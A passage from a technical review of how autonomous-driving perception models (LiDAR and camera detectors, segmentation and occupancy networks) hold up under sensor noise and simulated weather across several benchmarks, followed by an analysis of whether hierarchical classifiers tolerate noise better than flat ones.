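Noise harms Focals Conv-F much less than severe weather does. Gaussian noise on the LiDAR points lowers its AP by 4.5 points, while snow lowers it by 51.4. Snow, rain and fog account for 55% of the total AP it loses across the 20 corruption types in the table's source, and a corruption that simulates fast-moving objects accounts for another 24%. The six types of camera and LiDAR noise together account for 7%.

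EPNet and Focals Conv-F have almost the same relative corruption error (RCE), 14.9% and 14.3% respectively, but very different weaknesses. Gaussian LiDAR noise lowers EPNet's score by 21.8 points, nearly five times the drop for Focals Conv-F. Overall RCE doesn't show this difference.

A detector that is robust to bad weather can still be sensitive to sensor noise. RoboFusion-L loses less than 3 points in snow but 11.5 under Gaussian LiDAR noise, where its loss is more than twice that of Focals Conv-F.

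The columns do not all come from the same test. Thai and colleagues ran Focals Conv-F and MVX-Net themselves, but took EPNet's scores from the original benchmark and LoGoNet's from the developers of RoboFusion. Differences in software could explain a gap of one or two points, but are very unlikely to explain a 17-point gap.

### Why EPNet and Focals Conv-F react so differently

Impulse noise displaces up to a tenth of the LiDAR points but lowers EPNet's AP by only 1.1 points, so the detector handles a few bad points well and has more trouble with a small error in every point. Uniform noise, which probably has 58% of the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, lowers AP by 3.5 points. The loss under Gaussian noise is six times as large, although that noise is probably less than twice as strong. EPNet therefore probably tolerates weak noise and fails fairly suddenly somewhere within the range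 tested. The table averages the scores across severities, so it doesn't show where.

A common explanation is that detectors represent points differently. Focals Conv-F first sorts the points into small boxes called voxels, while EPNet computes features for individual points and adds image features to them. According to *Robo3D*, rounding positions to a grid hides small shifts and gives the network steadier features.

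This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a grid masks only errors much smaller than its cells. With the 16-centimetre squares of PointPillars, a Gaussian error of 2 centimetres along one axis moves about 10% of points into a neighbouring square, and an error of 10 centimetres moves 47%. Many voxel detectors use finer cells, so the same errors would move even more points into other cells.

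The evidence from other detectors is also mixed. LoGoNet uses voxels too, yet it loses 23.2 points under Gaussian LiDAR noise, slightly more than EPNet. In the tests for *Robo3D*, PointRCNN, which works on individual points, made fewer errors under position noise than SECOND, which uses voxels. Larger voxels, which round positions more coarsely, helped models that label individual points, but object detectors did better with smaller voxels under every corruption. This suggests that coarse rounding isn't what protects detectors.

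Image features are another possible cause. EPNet looks up the pixel that corresponds to each LiDAR point, so a displaced point can receive the features of the wrong pixel. But MVX-Net also samples the image at projected points, and its score drops by only 6.4 points.

EPNet and LoGoNet may fail for different reasons. When the Gaussian noise affects only the objects, EPNet loses 7.0 points and LoGoNet loses 29.4. If this noise is about as strong as the noise on the whole scene, EPNet is hurt mainly by noise in the background, which may produce false cars, and LoGoNet by noise on the cars themselves. These explanations are conjecture, because the detectors differ in many ways. A proper test would change one component of a single detector, such as its voxels, and retrain it.

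Simulated snow removes real LiDAR points, adds false ones and hides objects in the image. RoboFusion-L, which combines features from a large pretrained image model with denoising and adaptive sensor weighting, still reaches 85.29. If it was tested on the same simulated snow as the other detectors, then enough information survives to find most cars, and the other detectors fail to use it.

### Noise can also be worse than snow

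On nuScenes-C, the order is reversed, and Gaussian LiDAR noise lowers accuracy more than snow does. The mAP of BEVFusion, another detector that uses both cameras and LiDAR, falls from 68.5 to 62.8 in snow and to 60.6 under noise. DeepInteraction's mAP falls from 69.9 to 62.4 in snow and to 57.5 under noise.

The scoring rules do not explain the reversal, because the same displacement should lower the score more under KITTI's overlap rule than under nuScenes' distance rule. Training data might explain it better, since about 19% of the annotated frames in nuScenes show rain. But the detectors also differ, and nobody has separated these causes.

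The effect of crosstalk can vary greatly between detectors. Averaged over all severities, it lowers BEVFusion's score by 1.1 points and DeepInteraction's by 1.8. But when Thai and colleagues tested the MoME detector at severity 2, crosstalk cut its mAP from 71.2 to 10.8, while Gaussian LiDAR noise at the same severity lowered it by only 1.2 points. This result comes from one run of one detector and could be due to a quirk in how the software handles stray points, though such a quirk would still be dangerous in a vehicle.

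### The same LiDAR noise on different datasets

*Robo3D* tests 34 LiDAR-only models, including detectors and segmentation models, which assign a class to every point. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at three levels to recordings from KITTI, SemanticKITTI (KITTI recordings with a label for each point), nuScenes and Waymo Open, producing about 476,000 corrupted scans. Two of the resulting datasets, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, have the same names as the sets by Dong and colleagues but are different.

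Of the benchmark's eight corruptions, the one called motion blur is the closest to sensor noise, because it adds independent Gaussian errors to each point's coordinates. Real motion would shift neighbouring points together.

Detectors differed little under this noise. On the KITTI recordings, their errors ranged from 86% to 102% of those of a reference detector, CenterPoint. Segmentation models differed much more, and their results depended heavily on the dataset. The table gives errors as a percentage of those of MinkUNet, the reference model for segmentation:

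| Model and corruption | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder3D, position noise | 62% | 165% |
| FIDNet, position noise | 89% | 192% |
| GFNet, position noise | 62% | 153% |
| GFNet, crosstalk | 199% | 45% |

Under the same kind of noise, Cylinder3D makes 38% fewer errors than MinkUNet on one dataset and 65% more on the other. Part of this difference between datasets may come from MinkUNet, whose own sensitivity to noise can also vary. Either way, a claim that one architecture resists noise better than another needs results from more than one dataset.

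Detectors trained on data from 64-beam LiDARs were less robust to position noise and snow than those trained on nuScenes, which uses a 32-beam LiDAR. *Robo3D* conjectures that sparse training data makes a model less dependent on exact local detail. The more forgiving distance rule in nuScenes may also explain the difference.

### Cameras in the dark

Camera-only detectors are much more fragile. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, which tests 33 models that turn images from several cameras into a map seen from above. Thirty use only cameras and three add LiDAR. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at three severity levels to the nuScenes validation images, producing 866,736 corrupted images. Its main metric is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position,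 size, heading, speed and other attributes.

None of the eight corruptions is plain sensor noise, but "Dark", which imitates low light, is the closest. Under it, the detector DETR3D kept 66% of its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) on clean images, while the smallest versions of BEVDet and BEVerse kept only 12% and 13%. Snow was similarly destructive, and the detectors kept between 14% and 59% of their clean scores. Brighter images and fog did much less harm.

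Depth estimation is a likely reason for these differences. BEVDet and BEVerse estimate a distance for each pixel and use it to place image features on the map. DETR3D starts from possible object positions on the map and looks up the matching pixels, so it needs no separate depth estimate. Xie and colleagues compared the depth estimates of a related detector, BEVDepth, on clean and corrupted images. The errors were largest in snow and darkness, which also caused the largest drops in detection. This is a correlation, but the mechanism is clear because a wrong depth puts a pedestrian's features at the wrong place on the map.

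Adding LiDAR made BEVFusion much less sensitive to darkness. In the dark, the NDS of a camera-only version fell from 0.41 to 0.11, while that of the version with both sensors fell only from 0.71 to 0.68. A LiDAR-only version scored 0.69, so adding the camera made detection slightly worse in the dark.

Models that predict occupancy, meaning which small blocks of space around the vehicle are filled and by what, also lose accuracy. They are usually scored by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true blocks averaged over classes. In RoboBEV, TPVFormer's mIoU fell from 52% to 37% in the dark, 39% under motion blur and 19% in snow.

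Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, run an occupancy network on a small, low-power chip, using 8-bit numbers to save computation. It reaches an mIoU of 29.9% on the full validation set, about 93% of the full-precision version's score. This loss on clean data is much smaller than TPVFormer's loss under any of the three corruptions.

### Corrupting both sensors

Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, test five detectors that use camera and LiDAR on nuScenes, with ten corruptions at three levels. Their "Darkness" corruption adds Poisson-Gaussian noise to the images. They also have a "Motion Blur" corruption that adds Gaussian errors to the LiDAR points and the images. The share of clean NDS that the detectors keep, averaged over the three levels, varies as follows:

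| Corruption | Sensors affected | NDS kept |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness (Poisson-Gaussian noise) | camera | 93–99% |
| Motion Blur (Gaussian errors) | both | 83–87% |
| 70–90% of LiDAR points removed | LiDAR | 85–93% |
| LiDAR reduced to 16, 8 or 4 beams | LiDAR | 63–79% |
| Snow | both | 75–83% |
| Fog | both | 58–81% |
| Camera and LiDAR out of alignment | both | 69–81% |

Camera noise does little harm here because the LiDAR data stays intact, so the high scores are not evidence that the detectors can interpret noisy images.

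The number of lost points is a poor measure of severity. Removing 70–90% of the points at random hurts less than leaving only 4 to 16 of the 32 beams, even though the mildest beam setting keeps half the beams. Random removal thins out every surface, while missing beams leave wide gaps in which a pedestrian may receive no points.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends this design to 16 corruption types, six of which combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. It tests six detectors and four models that build detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and crossings. Losing either camera images or the LiDAR points on vehicles had little effect on the detectors, but losing both substantially degraded their performance. Tests with one fault at a time can therefore make a system look safer than it is. Snow affected the map builders most, reducing their mAP from 62–74 on clean data to 19–24.

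The benchmark ranks models by the average share of their clean performance that they keep under corruption. By this measure, the map builder HIMap comes last at 50.3% and MapTR comes first at 55.9%. Multiplying each share by the model's clean mAP (74.3 for HIMap, 62.5 for MapTR) gives an average mAP under corruption of 37.4 for HIMap and 34.9 for MapTR. HIMap therefore builds better maps than MapTR on both clean and corrupted data, despite its lower rank.

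### Results that recur and results that do not

The most consistent result, found in both RoboBEV and Robo3D, is that models that score better on clean data usually also score better under corruption, but do not keep a larger share of their clean score. One clear exception in RoboBEV is Sparse4D, which has a much higher clean NDS than DETR3D (0.54 against 0.42) but a lower one in the dark (0.25 against 0.28).

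Missing structure in the LiDAR data harms camera-LiDAR detectors in every benchmark that tests it. Missing beams are among the worst corruptions in both MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench. In RoboBEV, none of the three detectors that use LiDAR could work without any LiDAR points, although losing all camera images lowered their NDS by only 5–8%.

Rankings of detectors are less consistent. MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench have five detectors in common:

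| Detector | NDS kept, MultiCorrupt | NDS kept, MSC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| CMT | 86.5% | 67.2% |
| SparseFusion | 83.4% | 60.1% |
| BEVFusion | 83.0% | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 82.4% | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 79.5% | 59.0% |

CMT, which was trained with randomly missing sensors, ranks first in both MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench. BEVFusion ranks third in MultiCorrupt and last in MSC-Bench, although the two benchmarks use the same dataset and share five corruptions with identical settings. The choice of the other corruptions was enough to change its rank. The detectors are the same, so the much lower scores in MSC-Bench also reflect a harder set of corruptions.

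The harm from noise relative to snow also varies by benchmark, and so does how well particular LiDAR models resist noise. Designers of perception systems would most like these results to hold on the road.

### Does simulated corruption resemble the real thing?

Xie and colleagues checked their simulations partly by comparing the distribution of pixel values in simulated and real bad conditions, and found similar trends. This is weak evidence that the simulations are realistic, because a simulation can match the distribution and still miss what harms the detector. They also found that motion blur hardly changes the distribution but greatly reduces detection scores.

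Their other check is more convincing. They trained a camera detector on daytime images, with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it on real night images. Training with the corruptions raised its NDS at night from 0.085 to 0.125 and had almost no effect by day. On real rain, it raised the score from 0.320 to 0.330. The simulations therefore share something useful with real darkness, but the detector's night score was still less than a third of its daytime score of 0.388.

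A direct comparison requires real recordings of bad conditions. Wang and colleagues collected them for *S2R-Bench* with a car that carried a camera, an 80-beam LiDAR and two 4D radars, which measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. They drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024, on city streets, motorways and village roads, and through tunnels. The dataset contains 151 sequences of about 20 seconds each, with 10,117 labelled frames in total.

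It consists of three parts:

- **Real anomalies.** These frames show snow, fog, strong light, tunnels, blurred images and misaligned sensors. The published percentages imply about 8,100 frames, including 2,206 in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow, 1,604 in fog and 600 in strong light.
- **Clean data.** This part was recorded in normal weather and makes up most of the remaining 2,000 or so frames.
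- **Simulated anomalies.** Wang and colleagues took eight clean sequences from day and night and corrupted them with four existing tools: the software behind KITTI-C, MultiCorrupt, *Robo3D* and RoboDepth, which changes only images.

They then trained detectors on the clean part and tested them on the other two. PointPillars processed the LiDAR or radar data, and a detector called SMOKE processed the images. The table gives AP for cars at medium difficulty, with the range over the applicable simulation tools:

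| Condition | LiDAR, real | LiDAR, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 |
| Tunnel | 67.4 | 33.2–34.4 | – | – |
| Misalignment | 40.2 | 3.7–6.8 | 15.8 | 38.8 |
| Blurred image | – | – | 15.0 | 23.3–29.6 |

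The simulations at first appear far too harsh for LiDAR and too mild for cameras in fog. Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the score on real recordings, and most of the LiDAR simulations fail this test.

But the real and simulated frames show different streets and different cars. The paper doesn't report scores on the clean test frames, but its other results suggest them. *Robo3D* leaves images unchanged, and the camera detector scores exactly 38.78 under every *Robo3D* condition, so this is probably its clean score. By the same reasoning, the LiDAR detector's clean score is probably 33.20, which it reaches when a tool simulates strong light only in the images. The LiDAR detector would then have done far better in real snow than in clear weather. Snow does not make cars easier to find, so the snowy scenes must have been easier in other ways, perhaps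 because the cars were closer or less hidden. These differences between scenes may therefore explain most of the gap between real and simulated snow.

Much of the gap for misalignment comes from the labels. The simulation moves the LiDAR points but not the annotated boxes, so even a perfect LiDAR detector would place every car away from its box. In the real recordings, annotators drew the boxes around the LiDAR points, so the boxes still match the cars. The simulation leaves the images unchanged, so the camera detector reaches what is presumably its clean score.

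Radar mostly scored lower than LiDAR. In real fog, where radar should have an advantage, the two radars reached APs of 9.0 and 2.7, compared with 37.6 for LiDAR. Fog weakens radar waves very little, so the low scores are more likely due to sparse and imprecise radar points than to the weather. A version of Focals Conv that combined LiDAR and camera data scored 44.2 in light snow and 59.6 in moderate snow, which was not a clear improvement on PointPillars with LiDAR alone.

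Wang and colleagues also trained the detectors on each of the other two parts. For PointPillars with LiDAR, the scores on real anomalies were:

| Real test condition | Trained on clean data | Trained on real anomalies | Trained on simulated anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 52.9 | 37.1 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 59.1 | 39.9 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Tunnel | 67.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 |
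| Misalignment | 40.2 | 42.1 | 23.4 |

Training on simulated data made the detector worse in all five conditions. Simulated images helped in RoboBEV's night test, but there they supplemented a large training set. Here they replaced it and came from only eight sequences, so a lack of variety may be the main problem. Training on real anomalies improved the camera detector in the worst weather, raising its AP from 9.1 to 22.0 in moderate snow and from 7.9 to 21.5 in fog. After training on simulated images, it scored below 10 everywhere, even on other simulated images, which suggests that the training itself had failed.

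The table omits fog because the published values look wrong. For detectors trained on simulated data, the scores in real fog and in *Robo3D*'s simulated fog agree to two decimal places for the LiDAR and for both radars. The paper attributes this to a very realistic simulation. A copying error is much more likely, because the same three pairs of values also appear in the results for detectors trained on clean data.

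### Electronic noise in real recordings

The real frames in *S2R-Bench* contain the photon noise, LiDAR range error and radar noise that these sensors produce in traffic. About 41% of the real data comes from night drives, when photon noise is strongest relative to the signal. But the published scores do not separate night from day, and no frame has a less noisy version of the same scene for comparison. A low score in fog therefore combines the effects of noise, fog and the scene, which cannot be separated.

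The category for blurred images comes closest to a test of electronic noise, but its simulated and real images are degraded by different causes. Wang and colleagues base the simulation on Gaussian noise, which they describe as the usual model for the effects of heat in the electronics, interference and compression. The real images are blurred because mist or dust settled on the camera when it moved between warm and cold air. The difference in AP, 15.0 for real images against 23.3 to 29.6 for simulated ones, therefore does not show whether Gaussian noise is a realistic substitute for camera noise.

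The better evidence on whether simulated noise matches real recordings comes from Pais and colleagues. A person detector scored about the same on their noise-matched RAW images as on photographs taken in real low light. A similar test for LiDAR would be simple in principle. A parked car could scan the same street many times, and testers could average the scans into a nearly noise-free version, add simulated range error to it, and compare the detector's results with those on the original scans. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test, so nobody has checked in this way whether the LiDAR noise scores on KITTI-C predict performance with real sensors.

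## Whether hierarchical classifiers tolerate noise better than flat ones

Most of these detectors use flat classifiers, whose ordinary training treats mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist as just as bad as mistaking a pedestrian for a post. A class tree adds information about which classes are similar, for example by placing "pedestrian" and "cyclist" under "person", and "post" and "bin" under "object".

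Designers can use a class tree to make coarse-to-fine decisions, or use it only in the training loss to penalize mistakes between distant classes more than mistakes between close ones. They can also add coarse fallback, which lets a classifier stop at "person" when the evidence is too weak for a more exact answer.

Direct evidence about noise is scarce. Only one of the studies below measured ordinary accuracy on images with added noise. The others used adversarial attacks, robustness certificates, bad weather or clean data.

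### Wider margins between coarse classes

Suppose the score for "pedestrian" leads "cyclist" by 1 and "post" by 3, and noise makes both leads fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1. By the flip formula, "cyclist" overtakes "pedestrian" in 15.9% of noisy copies and "post" does in only 0.13%. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist still gives the correct coarse class, "person", so the coarse class is wrong far less often than the exact class. This difference is the main reason to expect hierarchies to help.

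A flat classifier has the same advantage, however. When it mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist, the label it sends to the planner still indicates that a person is there. The tree helps only if it leads to better scores or a better way of choosing a class from them.

Coarse classes can also have narrow margins. If a tree puts a cyclist under "person" and a parked bicycle under "object", its first decision must separate two things that look similar. People usually build class trees by meaning rather than appearance, but noise blurs shapes and textures.

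### When the first decision is wrong

A coarse-to-fine classifier with hard decisions cannot recover from an early mistake. Suppose the root, which makes the first decision, is right 98% of the time. The leaf classifier, which picks the final class, is right for 95% of the images that the root has sent to the correct group. The overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.95 = 0.931$$

The tree therefore beats a flat classifier with 92% accuracy and loses to one with 94%. Noise can reverse the second result. If it lowers the root's accuracy to 95% and the leaf's to 88%, the tree's accuracy falls to 83.6%. The tree then beats the better flat classifier if noise has lowered that classifier's accuracy to 82%, but still loses if the drop is only to 85%.

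The calculation changes if the leaf's 95% accuracy was measured on all images, including those the root gets wrong. Multiplying the two accuracies is then correct only if the classifiers fail independently. The combined accuracy can range from 93%, if they never fail on the same image, to 95%, if the leaf fails on every image the root gets wrong. A dark, grainy image is likely to cause errors in both, so multiplying tends to underestimate the combined accuracy.

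One remedy is to multiply the probabilities along each path and choose a class only at the end. Suppose the root gives "person" 0.45 and "object" 0.55. Inside "person", the pedestrian gets 0.9, while inside "object" the post and the bin get 0.5 each. A classifier that commits to a branch at the root picks "object" and can no longer find the pedestrian. Multiplying gives the pedestrian 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41 and the post and the bin 0.28 each, so the classifier picks the pedestrian.

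*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) notes that irrecoverable errors were a recurring problem in earlier designs with hard coarse decisions. Later designs let coarse groups overlap or sent an image to several leaf classifiers. The paper also notes that these designs usually enlarge the network, so it is unclear how much of any improvement comes from the tree.

There is also a theoretical case for trees when there are many classes. *On Flat versus Hierarchical Classification in Large-Scale Taxonomies* (Babbar, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) proves an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data. One part of the bound grows with the training errors made along the path through the tree, which tends to favour flat classifiers. Another grows with $k(k-1)$, summed over all decisions, where $k$ is the number of options at each. For 100 classes, a flat classifier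 has a sum of 9,900, while a tree with ten groups of ten has 11 × 90 = 990. With the ten classes of nuScenes, the flat sum is only 90, so a tree has much less to gain. The bound also assumes that the new data resemble the training data, which added noise violates.

### Sign shape from LiDAR, exact sign from the camera

Chandrasekaran and colleagues built a coarse-to-fine classifier for German road signs. The root uses LiDAR points to determine the sign's shape, such as round, triangular or octagonal. A smoothed classifier then uses the camera image to choose among signs of that shape. They designed it to resist attacks, since a sticker can change a sign's appearance in the image but hardly affects its outline in LiDAR data.

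The camera images came from a collection of 51,840 cropped pictures of signs in 43 classes. For the root classifier, the team spent about 40 hours finding signs in KITTI recordings and cutting out the matching LiDAR points, and obtained 3,138 examples. The root classifier was 98.01% accurate.

Knowing the shape can enlarge the certified radius, within which no change to the image can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Take noise of $s = 0.5$ and a round speed-limit sign. Suppose the base classifier names the correct sign in 60% of noisy copies, a triangular sign in 30%, another round sign in 5%, and further round signs in the rest. The radius is

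$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.6) - \Phi^{-1}(0.3)\right) = 0.25 \times (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19$$

If the LiDAR has shown that the sign is round, the triangular sign drops out and the runner-up has a share of 0.05:

$$R = 0.25 \times (0.253 + 1.645) = 0.47$$

This step is valid as long as the root is right. The proof bounds how fast each class's share of the noisy copies can change as the image changes, and it holds even if the shares of the remaining classes don't add up to one.

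But Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe renormalising the remaining probabilities, or rescaling them to add up to one. In the example, 0.6 and 0.05 become 0.86 and 0.07, and the radius grows to 0.63. The theorem does not support this if the rescaled numbers are shares of noisy copies, because rescaling does not change how the base classifier labels any copy. The larger radius can be wrong. Suppose the base classifier has flat, parallel boundaries, with the correct sign at one end, the round runner-up at the other and all the other signs in between. A change of just over 0.47 towards the runner-up then makes it more likely than the correct sign.

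A valid alternative is to make the base classifier choose a round sign for every noisy copy and count again. If the 30% of copies it had labelled triangular all go to the correct round sign, that sign's share rises to 90% and the radius to 0.73. If they all go to the runner-up, the radius falls to 0.16, which is smaller than before the LiDAR ruled anything out. The paper's claim that renormalisation can only increase the certificate therefore does not hold for this method.

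The recount also shows more directly how much shape information helps under noise. The base classifier names the sign correctly in 60% of noisy copies without the shape and in 60% to 90% with it, depending on how often its second choice was correct when the answer was "triangular".

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested 3,000 round and 3,000 triangular signs. Certified accuracy here is the share of signs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate:

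| Signs | Noise $s$ | Certified accuracy, flat | Certified accuracy, tree | Mean radius, flat | Mean radius, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.25 | 77.74% | 79.25% | 1.083 | 1.090 |
| Round | 0.5 | 56.54% | 58.39% | 1.620 | 1.642 |
| Round | 1.0 | 31.69% | 35.47% | 2.327 | 2.400 |
| Triangular | 0.25 | 71.60% | 76.45% | 1.107 | 1.127 |
| Triangular | 0.5 | 50.67% | 58.94% | 1.641 | 1.659 |
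| Triangular | 1.0 | 20.41% | 32.78% | 2.223 | 2.233 |

Accuracy rises in every row, and the gain is largest for triangular signs in strong noise. The mean radius grows by at most 3%. According to the paper, the runner-up for round signs was usually another round sign, so the shape did not rule it out.

The radii are probably estimates rather than strict guarantees. The means in the table are above 1.08, but a guaranteed radius at $s = 0.25$ cannot exceed 0.95 with 100,000 noisy copies per image (the number Cohen and colleagues used) and 99.9% confidence, even if every copy receives the same class.

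### How much of the gain comes from the tree

The flat classifier in this comparison had only the camera image, while the tree also had the object's shape from LiDAR. The improvement may therefore come entirely from the extra information. A fair test would give the LiDAR data to both classifiers.

The test also seems to have assumed that the root classified every sign's shape correctly. It used 6,000 signs, but only 3,138 had LiDAR points, so the shape of many signs must have come from the label. Counting root errors would still leave a gain for triangular signs, since 98% of 58.94% is 57.8%. But according to a footnote, the two classifiers have "comparable" overall certified accuracy, so the gains on round and triangular signs did not carry over to the full set.

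Sensor noise also affects the root of the hierarchy. On a LiDAR like KITTI's, a round sign 0.6 metres across receives about 14 points at 30 metres and three or four at 60 metres. A triangular sign of the same width and height receives about two points at 60 metres, too few to define a triangle. The paper does not report accuracy by distance.

Small position errors can also mislead a shape classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a second shape classifier, also about 98% accurate, and attacked it by moving LiDAR points. The attack succeeded in 89% to 98% of cases for three of the four shapes tested. They reported average depth changes of at most 1.2 to 3.2 centimetres for these shapes, while Ouster's OS1 LiDAR has random errors of 1 to 5 centimetres. Random errors are far less harmful than chosen ones of the same size, but the result is a reason to test the root classifier with realistic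 range noise before trusting it.

If both classifiers in a tree use the same image, an attacker needs to fool only one of them, so the tree's certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. If the root classifier uses LiDAR instead, this limit does not apply to changes in the camera image, but it still applies to noise that reaches both sensors.

### Trees without a second sensor

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried trees on two standard image collections, where root and leaves use the same picture. They trained all the classifiers on attacked images and measured adversarial accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack:

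| Images | Flat | Tree | Root alone | Average of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 38.77% | 45.46% | 84.25% | 52.1% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 87.13% | 84.72% | 93.68% | 86.3% |

The last column weights each leaf classifier by its number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the root separated living from non-living things. The leaves were much more accurate than the flat classifier, but the root then lowered accuracy by about seven points. Multiplying root and leaf accuracy gives 43.9%, close to the measured 45.46%.

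Splitting the classes into groups helps only if it makes the choice within each group easier. On MNIST, clustering the network's features put the digits 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and 1, 4, 7 and 9 in the other. The leaf classifiers, which choose a digit within each group, were no better than the flat classifier, so even a root classifier that always chose the right group could not have helped.

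Both results depend on the choice of baseline. The tree's lead on CIFAR-10 falls from 6.7 points to 0.7 when it is compared with a published flat classifier that reached 44.72%. On MNIST, the tree would outperform the flat baseline if that baseline were 82.35%, the figure in another of the paper's tables. Neither experiment tested random noise.

### A class tree in the training loss

Using the tree only in training avoids irreversible early decisions and adds no computation in the vehicle. Vaswani, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *All mistakes are not equal*, propose a method of this kind called CHAMP, for images that can have several labels at once. In one version, it multiplies the penalty for a wrong label $j$ by

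$$1 + \beta\,\frac{d(j)}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d(j)$ is the number of steps in the tree from $j$ to the nearest correct label, $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the tree, and $\beta$ sets the strength. From "pedestrian" it is two steps to "cyclist" and four to "post". With $\beta = 0.4$ and $d_{\max} = 4$, a false "cyclist" has a weight of 1.2 and a false "post" a weight of 1.4.

Vaswani and colleagues tested how noise affects ordinary accuracy. They trained classifiers on three sets of clean photographs and applied 12 corruptions, including Gaussian, photon and impulse noise, to the test images at five severities. Only those three corruptions were noise. They report that CHAMP improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a score much like AP, by 8.87% on average compared with an ordinary loss.

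This gain lowers the relative corruption error (RCE) only if it is larger than the percentage gain on clean images. There, CHAMP's gains were:

| Images | Ordinary loss | CHAMP | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 0.342 | 0.564 | 65% |
| Food201 | 0.577 | 0.593 | 2.8% |
| COCO | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.6% |

The three relative gains on clean data average 23%. If the 8.87% gain under corruption is also a mean over these three collections, it is smaller than the clean gain and mostly reflects a better model in general. CHAMP could still have reduced the damage from corruption on Food201 or COCO, where the clean gains were small. A single average over collections, corruptions and severities doesn't show whether it did, and doesn't separate noise from blur or fog.

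Even on clean data, the tree may contribute little to the improvement. Arranging the trees randomly lowered the score by only 2.74% on OpenImages and 0.9% on COCO. If Vaswani and colleagues measured these drops from CHAMP's own score, a random tree would still have scored about 0.55 on OpenImages, far above the 0.342 from the ordinary loss. Most of the improvement would then come from the heavier penalty on false labels.

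CHAMP's effect also depends on the ordinary loss it is added to. Adding CHAMP to a stronger loss designed for multiple labels lowered the score on OpenImages from 0.435 to 0.407 but raised the score on COCO from 0.751 to 0.768.

### Milder mistakes, but more of them

Bertinetto and colleagues used trees to make a classifier's mistakes less severe. One of their losses splits a prediction into steps down the tree and gives the deeper steps less weight. For a pedestrian it is

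$$L = -\lambda_1 \log p(\text{person}) - \lambda_2 \log p(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{person})$$

with $\lambda_h = e^{-\alpha h}$ at depth $h$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0.61 and 0.37, so training concentrates on getting "person" right. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

They tested this on photographs in 608 classes. The severity of a mistake is the height in the tree at which the predicted and true classes first share a group:

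| Loss | Images misclassified | Mean severity of a mistake | Mean severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Tree, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Tree, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |

The last column counts correct answers as zero. With the stronger setting, the average mistake is 6% milder but there are 18% more mistakes, so the classifier does worse overall, even when mistakes are scored by their distance in the tree. On photographs of plants and animals, a weak setting made mistakes about 4% milder without increasing their number.

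A classifier modified to output the conditional probabilities in the formula did worse on every measure than one that used the tree only in the loss. This favours training a flat classifier with a tree-based loss over building the tree into the network.

For driving, the class hierarchy would also have to reflect how dangerous each mistake is, which a dictionary or a biological taxonomy does not record. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example that mistaking a lamppost for a tree does little harm, while mistaking a person for a tree may be disastrous.

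Milder mistakes might still be a sign of robustness. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, compared 75 models and found that those that made milder mistakes on ordinary photographs were usually more accurate on very different pictures, such as sketches. They suggest that these models rely on lasting features, like an ostrich's long neck, instead of the grass behind it. Sensor noise is a different kind of change because it degrades both the neck and the grass. The result is also a correlation across models with very different training data, so it does not show that adding a class hierarchy to the loss would make a given model more robust.

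A newer loss function avoids the drop in accuracy in most cases. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, add each class's predicted probability to its parents' and also give the parents a share of the correct label. A pedestrian might be labeled 0.7 "pedestrian", 0.21 "person" and 0.09 root. Across six network designs and three image collections, the loss function improved accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 percentage points.

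Some of this gain is available without a tree. Label smoothing, a common technique, moves a little of the correct label to all other classes equally. On photographs of 555 kinds of birds, Chan and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary loss | Smoothing, no tree | Tree | Tree and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 73.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30.4% | 40.3% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
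| Swin-T | 41.5% | 47.3% | 44.0% | 47.1% |

For ResNet-50, smoothing without a tree provides 12.4 of the 14.1 points gained. The tree contributes far more for ConvNeXt-T than for ResNet-50, and it adds nothing beyond smoothing for Swin-T. All these scores are for clean images. They show that a tree can improve a classifier, and that any noise test needs a smoothed flat classifier as a baseline.

### Stopping at a coarse class

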